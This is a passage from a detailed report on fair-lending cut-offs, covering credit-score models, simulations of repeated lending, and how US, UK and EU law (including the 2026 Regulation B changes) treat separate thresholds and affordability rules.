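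| XGBoost, separate cut-offs | 0 | Just under 995 |

Switching to XGBoost raises profit by about 1%, and equalising access then uses up a little more than half of that gain. A lender that made both changes would close the gap in access and still earn more than before. The abstract of a revised version of *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* likewise concludes that the gains from machine learning outweigh the cost of separate cut-offs.

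The comparison depends on using the older model as the baseline. A lender could adopt XGBoost, use a single cut-off and keep the full 1% gain, so equal access still costs it 0.6%. Meursault told American Banker that machine learning in lending will become ubiquitous. If so, every lender will eventually have this gain, and the rule will look like a cost again. The better model makes the rule easier to introduce, particularly if a regulator approves both together, but the lender still has no reason of its own to lower the cut-off.

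The loss is small partly because LMI areas hold only about a fifth of the people. It is measured in numbers of good and bad loans, not dollars. The Philadelphia Fed states that the results hold for other ratios of loss to gain, though the extra defaults would cost more for a lender that loses more on each one.

Using separate cut-offs does not always cost a lender money. Purdue University's *Making AI credit decisions fairer without sacrificing performance* describes a method that sets a cut-off for each subgroup after a model has made its predictions. A version designed for performance alone still reduced disparities by about 31%. This can happen when a model's predictions are too pessimistic about one group, because a lender using a single cut-off then turns away customers who would have been profitable.

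Running two cut-offs may be harder in a real bank than in a simulation. Marc Butterfield, a senior vice president at First National Bank of Omaha, told American Banker that banks tighten their standards when they expect a recession, and that different criteria for different areas would then be very difficult to manage. He also feared that location data could lead to redlining, the practice of refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods. Meursault and colleagues would let lenders use location only to lower a cut-off.

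### Why an inaccurate score makes both kinds of mistake

XGBoost predicted repayment better than the logistic regression in both types of neighbourhood, but both models were less accurate in low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas. A less accurate model rejects too many people and also ranks applicants in the wrong order, so some good borrowers end up below the cut-off and some bad ones above it.

Suppose a poor model can only sort the 100 people in group A of the two-group example into "high" and "low". The high category contains 30 of the 40 people who repay with probability 0.9, and 5 of the 20 who repay with probability 0.5. Their average repayment probability is 84%, so the lender accepts all 35. It refuses the other 65, whose average is 56%. As a result, ten people who repay with probability 0.9 get no loan, and five who repay with probability 0.5 get a loan that leaves them worse off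 on average. The group's average gain is 13.9 points, compared with 21.0 if the lender knew everyone's repayment probability.

With a better model, the lender could swap these people. The group would gain 7.1 points, and the lender's profit would rise from 7.5 to 20 per 100 applicants. A lower cut-off cannot do this, because the lender has no way to pick the ten good applicants out of the low category. Every ten people it accepted at random from that category would reduce the group's average gain by another 2.4 points.

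When the lender already predicts well, lowering the cut-off becomes more effective than improving the predictions. Even a lender that knows every repayment probability refuses the 20 people in A who repay with probability 0.7. It will accept them only if it lowers the cut-off, unless a new model can tell which of them will repay.

A consistent error in one direction is easier to correct than noise. In the American online lender's loans, Coots and colleagues found that the risk model overestimated the risk of lending to women, and that loans to women returned 9.1% a year, compared with 8.3% for men. If a model misjudges everyone in a group by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so a different cut-off for the group would correct the decisions. Noise can put applicants in the wrong order, and changing the cut-off doesn't fix that.

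### Better models or better data

*How Costly is Noise?* examined why scores are less accurate for some groups, using credit files for 50 million Americans. A standard measure of how well a widely used credit score ranks people was 7% lower for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% lower for those in the bottom quarter of incomes. Training a separate model for each group or giving the smaller group more weight in training barely changed the difference. About half of the difference came from the information in the credit files. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few accounts, short histories, past defaults or only one type of loan, all of which make repayment harder to predict.

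The paper then simulated a mortgage market in which the scores were equally precise for both groups. Minority applicants' approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from fewer wrongful refusals. Low-income applicants' approval rate rose by only 0.8 points, partly because lenders also stopped making some loans they should have refused. A regulator who looked only at acceptance rates would see almost no benefit for low-income applicants, even though some of them would have avoided a bad loan.

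Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more optimistic about models. Their machine-learning model was more accurate than a widely used credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor-quality data better. These borrowers also rose in the ranking. The disagreement may be partly due to the samples, since Meursault and colleagues left out people already in default, while an earlier model by Albanesi and Vamossy included them. The results are also partly compatible, because a new model can help a group a great deal and still predict less accurately for it than for other groups.

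Better data would probably not close the whole gap in the Philadelphia study either. Even the perfectly informed lender in the two-group example accepts a much smaller share of future repayers in A than in B, because more of A's repayers come from risky categories. LMI residents default nearly twice as often as other people, so some of the six-point gap probably has the same cause. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that a model is worse for one group. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, found a similar pattern in Lending Club loans. The model identified 73% of low-income defaulters in advance but only 56% of high-income ones, even though its predicted risks matched actual default rates about equally well at every income level.

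### What equal-utility cut-offs would require

To give both types of neighbourhood the same average gain from lending, the lender would have to equalise

(share accepted and repaying) × (R − N) − (share accepted and defaulting) × (N − D),

where R, D and N are again the borrower's utilities for repaying, defaulting and being refused. The Philadelphia study estimates the two shares. It does not measure the three utilities, which could also differ between neighbourhoods.

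Using the assumed changes of +75 and −150 for everyone, the average gain under equal opportunity would be about 59 points in other areas and 53 in LMI areas. Lowering the LMI cut-off further could not close this gap, because even accepting every remaining repayer in LMI areas and no more defaulters would add less than 6 points. To close it, the lender would have to lend less elsewhere or reduce defaults among the people it had already accepted.

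To replace these assumed values, the study would need data on a particular loan, including its size, interest rate and length, and whether people defaulted on it. It would also need data on what refused applicants did instead, because someone in an LMI area who turns to a payday lender may lose more from a refusal than someone who can borrow from family. Default may also cost more in LMI areas, as Kermani and Wong's evidence on the prices of repossessed homes suggests.

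The hardest part would be measuring the gain for borrowers well above the cut-off. Randomly approving people just below it, as the South African lender did, measures the effect of a loan on marginal borrowers. Equal utility depends on the total gain of everyone who gets a loan, so researchers would also have to refuse some safe applicants at random, and few lenders or regulators would agree to that. The outcome-based rule needs less information, because a lender only has to know whether the next people below the LMI cut-off would gain from a loan. The lender could find this out with a small random trial in those neighbourhoods.

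## What happens after the first loans: models from 2020 to 2026

A loan that looks bad for a borrower may still be worth making if repaying it makes that person more likely to repay the next one. Valdrighi and colleagues added a second round of lending to the credit-score model and found that a lender that considers only profit can earn less in that round than one that lowers its cut-off for black applicants. But they count only refusals as harm to borrowers, so their result does not show whether the extra loans did harm. Models with more rounds predict benefit in some conditions and harm in others, depending largely on what happens to people who default.

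### Judging cut-offs by the population they produce

Lenders normally compare rules on past data, where any move towards fairness costs them something. In the new model, the lender chooses a cut-off for each group to minimise

(1 − *w*) × lender's loss + *w* × unfairness,

where *w* is a fairness weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives the most profitable cut-offs. The lender applies its cut-offs, everyone's score changes, and the same people come back and face the same cut-offs again. Each pair of cut-offs changes scores in its own way, so each one meets a different population in the second round. One weight beats another if it does at least as well in that round on both the lender's loss and fairness, and better on one of them.

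An applicant's score rises by a fixed amount after a repayment and falls by a fixed amount after a default. After a refusal, it falls or stays the same. The applicant is then as likely to repay as people in the same group who already had the new score.

### Why a loan just below the break-even can pay off

Take an applicant exactly at the lender's break-even, so that the first loan earns nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the next loan to them is profitable. If they default, their score falls and the lender refuses them next time, at no further cost. A lender that refused this applicant at the start would refuse them again in the second round and earn nothing. Accepting them therefore raises the lender's average profit in the second round by

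*l* × (chance of repaying after one repaid loan − lender's break-even),

where *l* is the lender's loss on a default. The lender in the two-group example loses 4 on a default and breaks even at 0.8. If one repaid loan raises an applicant's chance of repaying from 0.8 to 0.9, the formula gives 4 × 0.1, or 0.4. An applicant slightly below the break-even costs the lender a little at first and brings nearly the same gain afterwards.

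For applicants further below the break-even, the first loss is no longer small. Valdrighi and colleagues leave it out, comparing the lender's losses only in the second round. The next table adds up all the rounds for two applicants from group A, one who repays with probability 0.7 and one with probability 0.5. It assumes that a single repaid loan permanently raises the chance of repaying to 0.9, and that the lender stops lending to anyone who defaults.

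| Loans on offer | Lender's profit, applicant at 0.7 | Borrower's change in score, applicant at 0.7 | Lender's profit, applicant at 0.5 | Borrower's change in score, applicant at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.50 | +7.5 | −1.50 | −37.5 |
| Up to two | −0.15 | +44.3 | −1.25 | −11.3 |
| Up to three | +0.17 | +77.3 | −1.03 | +12.4 |

In the second round alone, the lender profits from both applicants, by an average of 0.35 and 0.25. Once we include the first loan, the lender needs three rounds to make money on the safer applicant and ten on the riskier one.

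Borrowers recover sooner. An applicant who repays with probability 0.5 loses 37.5 points on average from a single loan but can expect a small gain over three. Equal acceptance at 80% hurts group A because of applicants like this, so the harm could disappear within three rounds. But that requires one repaid loan to turn a poor risk into a good one. If repaying the first loan raised the chance of repaying the next only from 0.5 to 0.6, the second loan would lower the borrower's score by 15 points on average.

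There is little evidence that real borrowers improve this much. A score is partly a record of past repayments, so repaying a loan can raise it even if the borrower's income and savings haven't changed. The online borrowers whom Chava and Paradkar followed had higher scores at first and more credit-card defaults later. A lender may also pay for a borrower's improvement without earning anything from it, because the borrower can use the better score to get the next loan from a cheaper competitor.

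### Maximin and equality in the simulation

Valdrighi and colleagues test two definitions of fairness, both based on refusal rates. Under maximin, the lender tries to lower the refusal rate of whichever group it refuses more often. Under equality, it tries to close the gap between the two groups' refusal rates, which, if fully enforced, means equal acceptance rates.

Under maximin, neither group's acceptance rate ever falls as the fairness weight rises, because refusing more people in the better-off group costs the lender money and does nothing for the other group. Equality allows levelling down, where the lender narrows the gap by accepting fewer people from the better-off group. The paper proves that a higher weight under equality never raises that group's acceptance rate.

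For the simulation, they drew 500,000 applicants, 12% black and 88% white, from the same US credit-score data that Liu and colleagues used. The lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment probability of about 83%. Its most profitable cut-offs are about 655 for black applicants and 600 for white applicants. The cut-off for black applicants is higher because black borrowers in these data repaid less often at a given score.

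With a gain of 75 points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting, maximin lowers the black cut-off and leaves the white one near 600. The lender's second-round loss falls as the weight rises from 0 to about 0.2. Under equality, the white cut-off rises to 700 as the weight approaches 0.4. Because white applicants are the large majority, the lender loses more good customers among them than it gains among black applicants. Its second-round loss is therefore lowest at a weight of zero, and fairer policies no longer save it money.

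Valdrighi and colleagues repeated the maximin runs with a smaller and a larger gain for repaying. In both cases, a fairer policy beats every weight below a certain minimum. The table gives that minimum, the matching cut-off for black applicants, and the borrower's break-even. The break-even appears twice because the simulation takes 50 points off the score of everyone the lender refuses, while Liu and colleagues took off none.

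| Gain for repaying | Smallest unbeaten fairness weight | Cut-off for black applicants | Borrower's break-even if a refusal costs nothing | Borrower's break-even if a refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | 0.09 | 655 → 620 | 80% | 53% |
| 75 points | 0.19 | 655 → 580 | 67% | 44% |
| 150 points | 0.27 | 655 → 550 | 50% | 33% |

The more a repaid loan raises a score, the further the lender can lower the cut-off for black applicants before its second-round results suffer. With the smallest gain in score, that cut-off is still above the one for white applicants, but with the two larger gains it is below. The cut-offs are easier to interpret than the weights, because Valdrighi and colleagues rescale the lender's loss and the refusal rate to cover the same range. A weight of 0.19 therefore doesn't measure how much money one refusal is worth.

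### A refusal is the only cost to borrowers

The simulation does not refute the finding that equal acceptance can hurt a protected group, because it counts a refusal as a harm of 1 to the applicant and a loan as a harm of 0, even if the borrower defaults. Under this rule, accepting more people can harm borrowers only by leading to later refusals. The paper proves that even with those included, a lower cut-off never makes a group's result worse. In the two-group example, raising A's acceptance rate from 60% to 80% is an improvement by this measure of fairness because it halves refusals, even though it lowers the group's average change in score from 22.5 to 15.0 points.

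Valdrighi and colleagues note that a small reduction in the cut-off does not lower borrowers' expected scores if the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers do. In their simulation the lender breaks even at 83%. If a refusal does not lower a person's score, borrowers break even at 80% when repaying adds 37.5 points to their score, and at 50% when it adds 150. In the first case, moving the cut-off from 655 to 620 could easily bring in people whose expected scores would fall. In the second, the cut-off can drop much further before that happens, though it also drops by three times as much.

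The 50-point penalty for a refusal makes the extra loans look safer for borrowers. It is a third of the penalty for a default, which seems far too much for the effect of a refusal on a credit score. The penalty does not affect the lender's gain, because an applicant below the cut-off gets no loan in the second round whether their score stays the same or falls.

### Better accuracy from worse borrowers

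A lender's results can also improve because its decisions have made people less likely to repay. To show this, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that a default lowers a score by 150 points, while repaying doesn't raise it and being refused doesn't lower it. They judge the lender by accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counts against it as much as accepting someone who defaults.

Suppose that 100 applicants each repay with probability 0.45. A lender that refuses them all makes 45 mistakes in each of two rounds, because 45 of them would have repaid. If it lowers its cut-off and accepts them all in the first round, 55 default. Suppose that defaulting lowers an applicant's chance of repaying to 0.1, while the other 45 applicants keep theirs. In the second round, the lender refuses the 55 who defaulted, of whom about 5 or 6 would have repaid, and accepts the other 45, of whom about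 25 default. It makes about 30 mistakes in that round instead of 45, but the group's average chance of repaying has fallen from 0.45 to 0.26.

In the simulation, accuracy also improves in the second round as the fairness weight rises, while black applicants become less likely to repay. Better predictions in a later year are therefore poor evidence that a fairness rule has helped anyone. A lender that measures its results by profit instead of mistakes sees no improvement in the second round, because it earns nothing by correctly refusing someone.

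Equal opportunity, which counts wrongful refusals, can mislead in a similar way. If a refusal damages people's finances more than a default would, some applicants the lender refuses will later be unable to repay a loan. They then no longer count as wrongly refused, so a stricter lender can appear fairer in the next round.

A real lender would also struggle to measure these effects, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that a fair result among accepted borrowers does not guarantee one in the whole population. Accepted borrowers can't be used to test for equal opportunity, because the acceptance rate among them is 100% in both groups and the gap is always zero. A lender can predict the missing outcomes, but errors in those predictions matter more in the group it refuses more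 often. If it refuses 60% of one group and 20% of the other, and underestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both, it will overstate the gap in repayment rates by 4 points. They propose lending to some people the lender would otherwise refuse, and using their results to check the predictions.

### Many rounds of lending

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* stops after one change in scores and leaves longer sequences to future work. An earlier model does follow borrowers until the population settles. In 2020, Zhang, Tu and colleagues, in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, divided each group into people who would repay and people who would not. The lender sees only a score, and in each round it picks the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy the fairness rule. After each decision, people may move from one category to the other:

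next share of repayers = (share of non-repayers × chance of becoming a repayer) + (share of repayers × chance of remaining one).

Both chances depend on whether the person got a loan. A loan may help people and make them more likely to repay next time, or it may give them less reason to make an effort.

Suppose that a loan raises the chance that a non-repayer becomes a repayer from 20% to 40%, and the chance that a repayer remains one from 70% to 90%. The share of repayers then settles at 80% if the lender accepts everyone and at 40% if it refuses everyone. If the chances with and without a loan were swapped, these two results would be swapped too.

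Zhang and colleagues prove that if scores are equally informative in both groups but the groups respond differently to decisions, equal acceptance and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap when the leg-up is stronger than the loss of motivation, and widen it when the loss of motivation is stronger. If the groups would have ended up equal anyway but their scores are not equally informative, either rule pushes them apart. In *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions’ Policies and Population Qualifications*, Montaseri and Gohari (2024) find that a softer rule, a penalty for unequal acceptance rates, can also stop groups from converging, although they identify conditions that prevent this.

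In a simulation with US credit scores, Zhang and colleagues found that equal acceptance generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. This seems to contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues assumed that every loan helps the borrower, even one who defaults.

Harm becomes possible when loans help repayers and hurt defaulters. Zhang and colleagues mention this combination, but their main theorems do not cover it, and they warn that small changes in the numbers can reverse the outcome. In the example above, suppose that non-repayers who get a loan have only a 5% chance of becoming repayers, because the default leaves them in debt. If the lender accepts everyone, the share of repayers settles at 33%, below the 40% it would reach with no lending. If the lender accepts only repayers, the share settles at 67%. Active harm can therefore last indefinitely,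 and more lending helps only if enough of it goes to people who can repay.

Two groups can also converge to a repayment rate lower than either group's starting rate. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, any equal-treatment rule brings the groups to the same repayment rate, as long as the lenders estimate repayment correctly, while lenders that pursue profit separately in each group can make the groups' repayment rates diverge. If the lender accepts everyone in that model, the average repayment rate shrinks by a constant factor each round. With a factor of 0.9, a rate of 70% would fall to 41% after five rounds.

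In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) simulate 12,000 men and 12,000 women who can apply for loans repeatedly, and measure the wealth gap between them. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has had more approvals. With no fairness rule, the men end up ahead by about 1,181 units of wealth on average. A penalty for breaking equal opportunity reduces the gap only to 1,087, because men apply about four times as often as women and get more loans in total. A penalty on the wealth gap itself reduces it to 46.5, and the lender keeps about two-thirds of its maximum profit.

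In several runs, the simulated lender learned to approve almost everyone. Acceptance rates were then nearly equal, which does little for a group that rarely applies, and the wealth gap exceeded 3,000, the largest in the study. The simulation cannot show whether the loans did harm, because defaulting does not change a borrower's wealth in the model.

### Lenders that invest less in prediction

In all of these models, the quality of the lender's information is given. Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *"Un"Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, let the lender decide how much to spend on telling good applicants from bad ones. They assume that the same spending separates the two less well in the protected group, and they compare equal opportunity with a single cut-off for everyone.

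In this model, equal opportunity lowers the protected group's cut-off if the lender's accuracy stays the same, so more of the group's repayers get loans. But the lender earns less from being accurate, because it has to accept more risky applicants in the protected group or turn away safe applicants in the other group. It therefore spends less on accuracy and becomes more cautious with both groups.

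We can see how large the second effect can be by putting numbers into their formulas. Suppose that the two groups are the same size, that half of each would repay, and that a default costs 1.5 times the profit on a repaid loan. As the lender spends more on screening, it gets better at telling repayers from defaulters, but only 80% as fast in the protected group. Suppose also that accuracy is expensive enough that a lender using one cut-off for both groups accepts 50% of the protected group's repayers and 56% of the comparison group's. Under equal opportunity, the lender would accept 56% of repayers in both groups if it kept the same accuracy, but it cuts its effort by about a third and accepts only 30% in both. The share of the protected group's borrowers who repay also falls from 83% to 80%.

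Equal opportunity helps the protected group when defaults cost the lender little. If a default costs only 1.05 times the profit on a repaid loan, and the cost of accuracy is again set so that a single cut-off reaches 50% of the protected group's repayers, equal opportunity raises that figure to about 52%. Fu and colleagues prove that the protected group loses access when the expected loss from its bad applicants is high enough compared with the expected profit from its good ones. They obtain a similar result for any rule that requires a lower cut-off for the protected group than for the other group, as equal acceptance usually does. In a two-period extension, the harm is greater if lenders learn about a group by lending to it, because fewer loans now also mean poorer predictions later.

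Hardt and colleagues had predicted the opposite, arguing that equal opportunity moves the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the lender, which then has a reason to build a better model. Under equalized odds, the group whose repayment is harder to predict limits what the lender can achieve in both groups, so better data on that group become especially valuable.

The disagreement comes largely from different assumptions about how lenders can improve their predictions. In the model of Fu and colleagues, spending improves predictions for both groups in a fixed proportion, so the lender cannot invest in the protected group alone. Hardt and colleagues imagine a lender that can collect new information about the people it predicts worst. If lenders can cheaply fill the gaps in the thin credit files that *How Costly is Noise?* described, for instance with records of rent payments,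 equal opportunity could encourage them to do so. If they can improve predictions only by spending more on one model for everyone, the prediction of lower investment is more plausible, at least where defaults are expensive.

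## What the law allows: separate cut-offs and bans on unaffordable loans

A US lender may not set different cut-offs for black and white applicants, even to help black applicants. This rules out most of the adjustments described so far, because equalising acceptance rates or utility usually takes a separate cut-off for each group. A lender can still change its cut-off for everyone, but no federal law requires it to accept the same share of each group. For many kinds of loan, American, British and European laws require lenders to check that each applicant can afford to repay. In the two-group example, such a minimum standard, if neither too loose nor too strict, would stop equal acceptance from hurting group A.

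### Race and sex in a US credit decision

The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, set out in the U.S. Code as *Equal Credit Opportunity* (2020). It bars lenders from discriminating against any applicant, in any aspect of a credit transaction, on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also bars them from discriminating against people because they receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. Because the Act protects "any applicant", a white applicant whom a lender refuses because of race has the same claim as a black one.

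The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has administered since 2011. The commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistical scoring system to use age, as long as age does not count against elderly applicants, but bars it from using any other protected characteristic. A lender can therefore score older applicants more generously, but not women or black applicants.

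Lenders often don't know an applicant's group. The FDIC's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)*, a guide from a US bank regulator, explains that lenders generally may not ask about race or sex, with exceptions such as monitoring compliance with fair lending laws. Mortgage lenders collect this information for this purpose but may not use it to decide who gets a loan.

### Unequal effects without intent

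Until July 2026, Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", which lawyers call disparate impact. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the change, quotes the old wording. Under that wording, a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well with less unequal effects.

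The effects test never required equal acceptance rates. In the two-group example, a single cut-off of 0.8 accepts 40% of group A and 80% of group B, which is a disproportionate effect. The lender would answer that it loses money on anyone below 0.8. If 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A, raising A's acceptance rate to 80% would cost the lender a fifth of its profit, so equal acceptance would not meet the same business need equally well. A better prediction model might meet it, as the machine-learning model did in the Philadelphia study, and a lender that refused to adopt one would have had a weaker defence.

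In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible. That November the CFPB proposed removing it from Regulation B. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal, but the CFPB adopted it unchanged on 22 April 2026. Regulation B now provides that the effects test does not apply under the Act.

The CFPB's main argument is that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not refer to the consequences of actions. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to such consequences and when that reading fits the law's purpose. NCLC replies that the Court had approved disparate-impact claims under an employment law that also used the words "on the basis of", and that Congress had this approach in mind for credit. The CFPB accepts that congressional reports from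 1975 and 1976 support the older reading, but gives the text more weight. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

The CFPB also has a practical concern, that lenders will take protected characteristics into account to reduce the risk of being sued. The US housing department, HUD (2026), similarly argues that disparate-impact liability encourages "racial balancing", in a proposal about organisations that receive federal housing money. If a lender in the two-group example responded to the risk of being sued by matching its acceptance rates at 80%, group A would be worse off. So the concern is reasonable, but it depends on lenders not trusting the business-need defence. A lender that trusted it could keep a well-founded cut-off and look for better predictions instead.

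### Lawsuits and other laws on unequal effects

The new Regulation B has been in force since 21 July 2026. Four organisations, led by the National Fair Housing Alliance, sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May to have it set aside. According to the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. The losing side is expected to appeal, according to the blog, and the case will probably reach the Supreme Court.

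The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on 29 October. They are challenging the end of the effects test and changes to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special lending programmes. Rouzer (2026) announced the lawsuit for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

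Even if both lawsuits fail, some lenders will still have to justify unequal effects. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling concerned the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home or used to improve one. In January, HUD (2026) proposed removing its regulations on disparate-impact claims and leaving the question to the courts. That change was still a proposal in August, and it would not overturn the ruling. However, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

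State law covers some other loans, such as car loans and credit cards. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong statutes. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending and other fields, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

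The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging New Jersey's rule, which was adopted in December 2025. In the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Lawsuit challenges New Jersey's disparate impact rule*, the association's lawyers object that a business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, and they argue that the only reliable way to avoid liability is to sort customers by race. If they are right about the burden of proof, a lender in New Jersey has more reason to equalise its acceptance rates than a lender that only has to defend its cut-off against a particular alternative. But the law doesn't require equal rates, and sorting customers by race would break federal law.

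### Special purpose credit programmes

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes one exception that could have allowed a separate cut-off, for special purpose credit programmes. These lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and may refuse everyone else. For decades, a commercial lender could limit such a programme to one race or sex. The lender needed a written plan, and had to show that the people it aimed to help probably would not get the credit under its usual standards, or would get it on worse terms.

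A lender could have followed the outcome-based rule of Liu and colleagues, in a form that the regulations allowed, by setting up a programme for group A with a cut-off of 0.7. The 20 in every 100 group A applicants who repay with probability 0.7 would have been natural candidates for it.

The April 2026 rule stops commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes. They can still use other protected characteristics, such as age or religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been refused because of that characteristic. Few programmes could meet this condition. A lender that refused people because of their religion would already be breaking the law, and the lender in the two-group example refuses people who repay with probability 0.7 because it loses money on them, whatever their group.

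The new wording also excludes people who would get a loan anyway, but on worse terms. A commercial lender therefore cannot use one of these programmes just to offer a cheaper loan to someone it would have accepted at the ordinary price. *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in June the CFPB also withdrew its earlier guidance on the programmes.

These limits do not apply to non-profit lenders or to programmes that federal or state law authorises. A non-profit could still run a programme for a disadvantaged racial group under Regulation B, though it might face a claim under older civil rights laws against intentional racial discrimination. Commercial lenders can also design programmes that use no protected characteristic. The CFPB gives the example of new products for people who have little experience of credit or whose past lenders did not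 report to credit bureaus. Such a programme could reach good borrowers in group A whose credit files contain little information.

### Minimum standards for every borrower

Affordability rules apply the same test to everyone. They set a minimum standard that lenders must meet, but lenders may be stricter.

| | US mortgages | UK consumer credit | EU consumer credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and Regulation Z | Financial Conduct Authority rules, in force since November 2018 | 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026 |
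| What the lender must check | Whether the borrower has a reasonable ability to repay | Whether the borrower can repay without borrowing more, missing other bills or suffering serious financial harm | Whether the borrower is likely to repay as agreed |
| Evidence | Verified income or assets, debts, other housing costs and credit history | Income, and spending where relevant, in proportion to the risk | Income, expenses and other financial circumstances |

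The American rule, a response to the loose lending before the 2007–08 crisis, covers most home loans. The lender must decide in good faith whether the borrower can repay, using documents such as tax returns or payslips, and cannot rely on the value of the house. If it doesn't do this, the borrower can claim damages and use the failure as a defence against foreclosure. Lenders get legal protection by making "qualified mortgages", which exclude risky features such as interest-only payments and generally limit fees and interest rates. Credit card companies must also consider whether customers can make their minimum payments, but there is no general federal rule of this kind for personal loans. The CFPB adopted one for payday loans in 2017 but revoked its main provisions in 2020, before lenders had to comply.

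British rules separate the lender's risk of losing money from the customer's risk of harm. These are the two break-evens from the first section, although the regulator does not express them as probabilities. Someone who repays a payday loan on time by missing the rent is a good risk for the lender, but the loan was unaffordable. British marginal payday borrowers later defaulted more on their other debts, a harm that a check on the new loan alone would have missed.

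The EU directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many small and interest-free loans that the previous directive left out. A separate directive covers mortgages. Lenders already had to assess whether a borrower could repay, but they may now lend only if the assessment indicates that repayment is likely. They must carry out the assessment in the consumer's interests, and the consumer can ask for a human review if it was automated.

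If we express such a floor as a repayment probability, we can see how it would interact with equal acceptance. In the next table, we again assume that 180 of 1,000 applicants are in group A.

| Minimum repayment probability for everyone | Acceptance rate in both groups | Average change in A | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | +15.0 | +42.0 |
| 2/3 | 60% | +22.5 | +31.5 |
| 0.8 | 40% | +21.0 | +21.0 |

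Without a floor, equal acceptance leads the lender to make harmful loans to A. A floor at the borrower's break-even point of two-thirds prevents these loans. The lender then cannot accept more than 60% of A, so it must lower B's rate to 60% too. A gets its best possible outcome, but B loses 10.5 points. A floor of 0.8 is too strict, and under it A gains nothing from equal acceptance and B loses half its gain.

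A floor also helps when there is no fairness rule and the lender is less cautious than its borrowers. In the earlier example of a lender that accepted everyone, a floor of two-thirds would prevent harmful loans in both groups. An equal-utility rule prevented them only in A, whereas a floor applies to each loan regardless of how the groups compare.

None of these laws sets the floor at a particular probability of repayment. If courts took "likely" in the EU directive to mean more than 50%, a lender could still accept someone with a 60% chance of repaying, whose score would fall by 15 points on average in the example. The right floor also depends on the loan. In the mortgage example, where borrowers break even at a 20% chance of repaying, a floor of two-thirds would exclude many people who could expect to benefit.

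### Lowering the cut-off for the protected group

Suppose a commercial lender in the United States wants equal utility for the two groups, which are defined by race. It might start by lowering A's cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7. Anyone in B who also repays with probability 0.7 can then complain that the lender refused them because of their race. The lender's wish to help A is no defence under Regulation B, and the exception for special programmes no longer applies.

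The lender could lower the cut-off to 0.7 for everyone. In the original example, this gives the same result as a separate cut-off for A, because nobody in B has a 0.7 probability of repaying. If some people in B did, a shared cut-off would cost the lender more than a separate one, but it would help those borrowers.

However, a common cut-off cannot make the groups' utilities equal. To equalise them, the lender would have to raise B's cut-off, as it usually does under the equal-utility rule, and refuse hundreds of good applicants in B because of their race. This is as unlawful as refusing applicants in A because of theirs, so the ban also protects B from being made worse off just to make the groups equal.

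Setting a lower cut-off by neighbourhood, as in the Philadelphia study, is legally safer because a neighbourhood's income is not a protected characteristic. But under the CFPB's new commentary, a neutral criterion still counts as discrimination if the lender uses it as a proxy "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected characteristic. A lender would have a good defence if it chose low-income areas to reach people on low incomes, but would be taking a serious legal risk if its internal documents showed that it chose them to increase lending to black applicants.

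British law leaves a little more room for a lower cut-off for one group. The Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination in services but allows proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. A lender would have to show that a separate cut-off was proportionate, which would be difficult if a lower cut-off for everyone would do nearly as much good. The Act also still covers indirect discrimination, the British counterpart of disparate impact. In the EU, the 2023 directive bans discrimination in access to credit but permits different conditions that objective criteria justify. Repayment risk is an obvious candidate, but a wish to equalise group averages is much less certain to qualify.

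### Raising the cut-off for the protected group

A lender might also want a higher cut-off for A if loans hurt people in A more than people in B with the same chance of repaying. This was the case in the mortgage example with the larger discount on repossessed homes, where borrowers broke even at a 20% chance of repaying in the comparison group and about 34% in the protected group.

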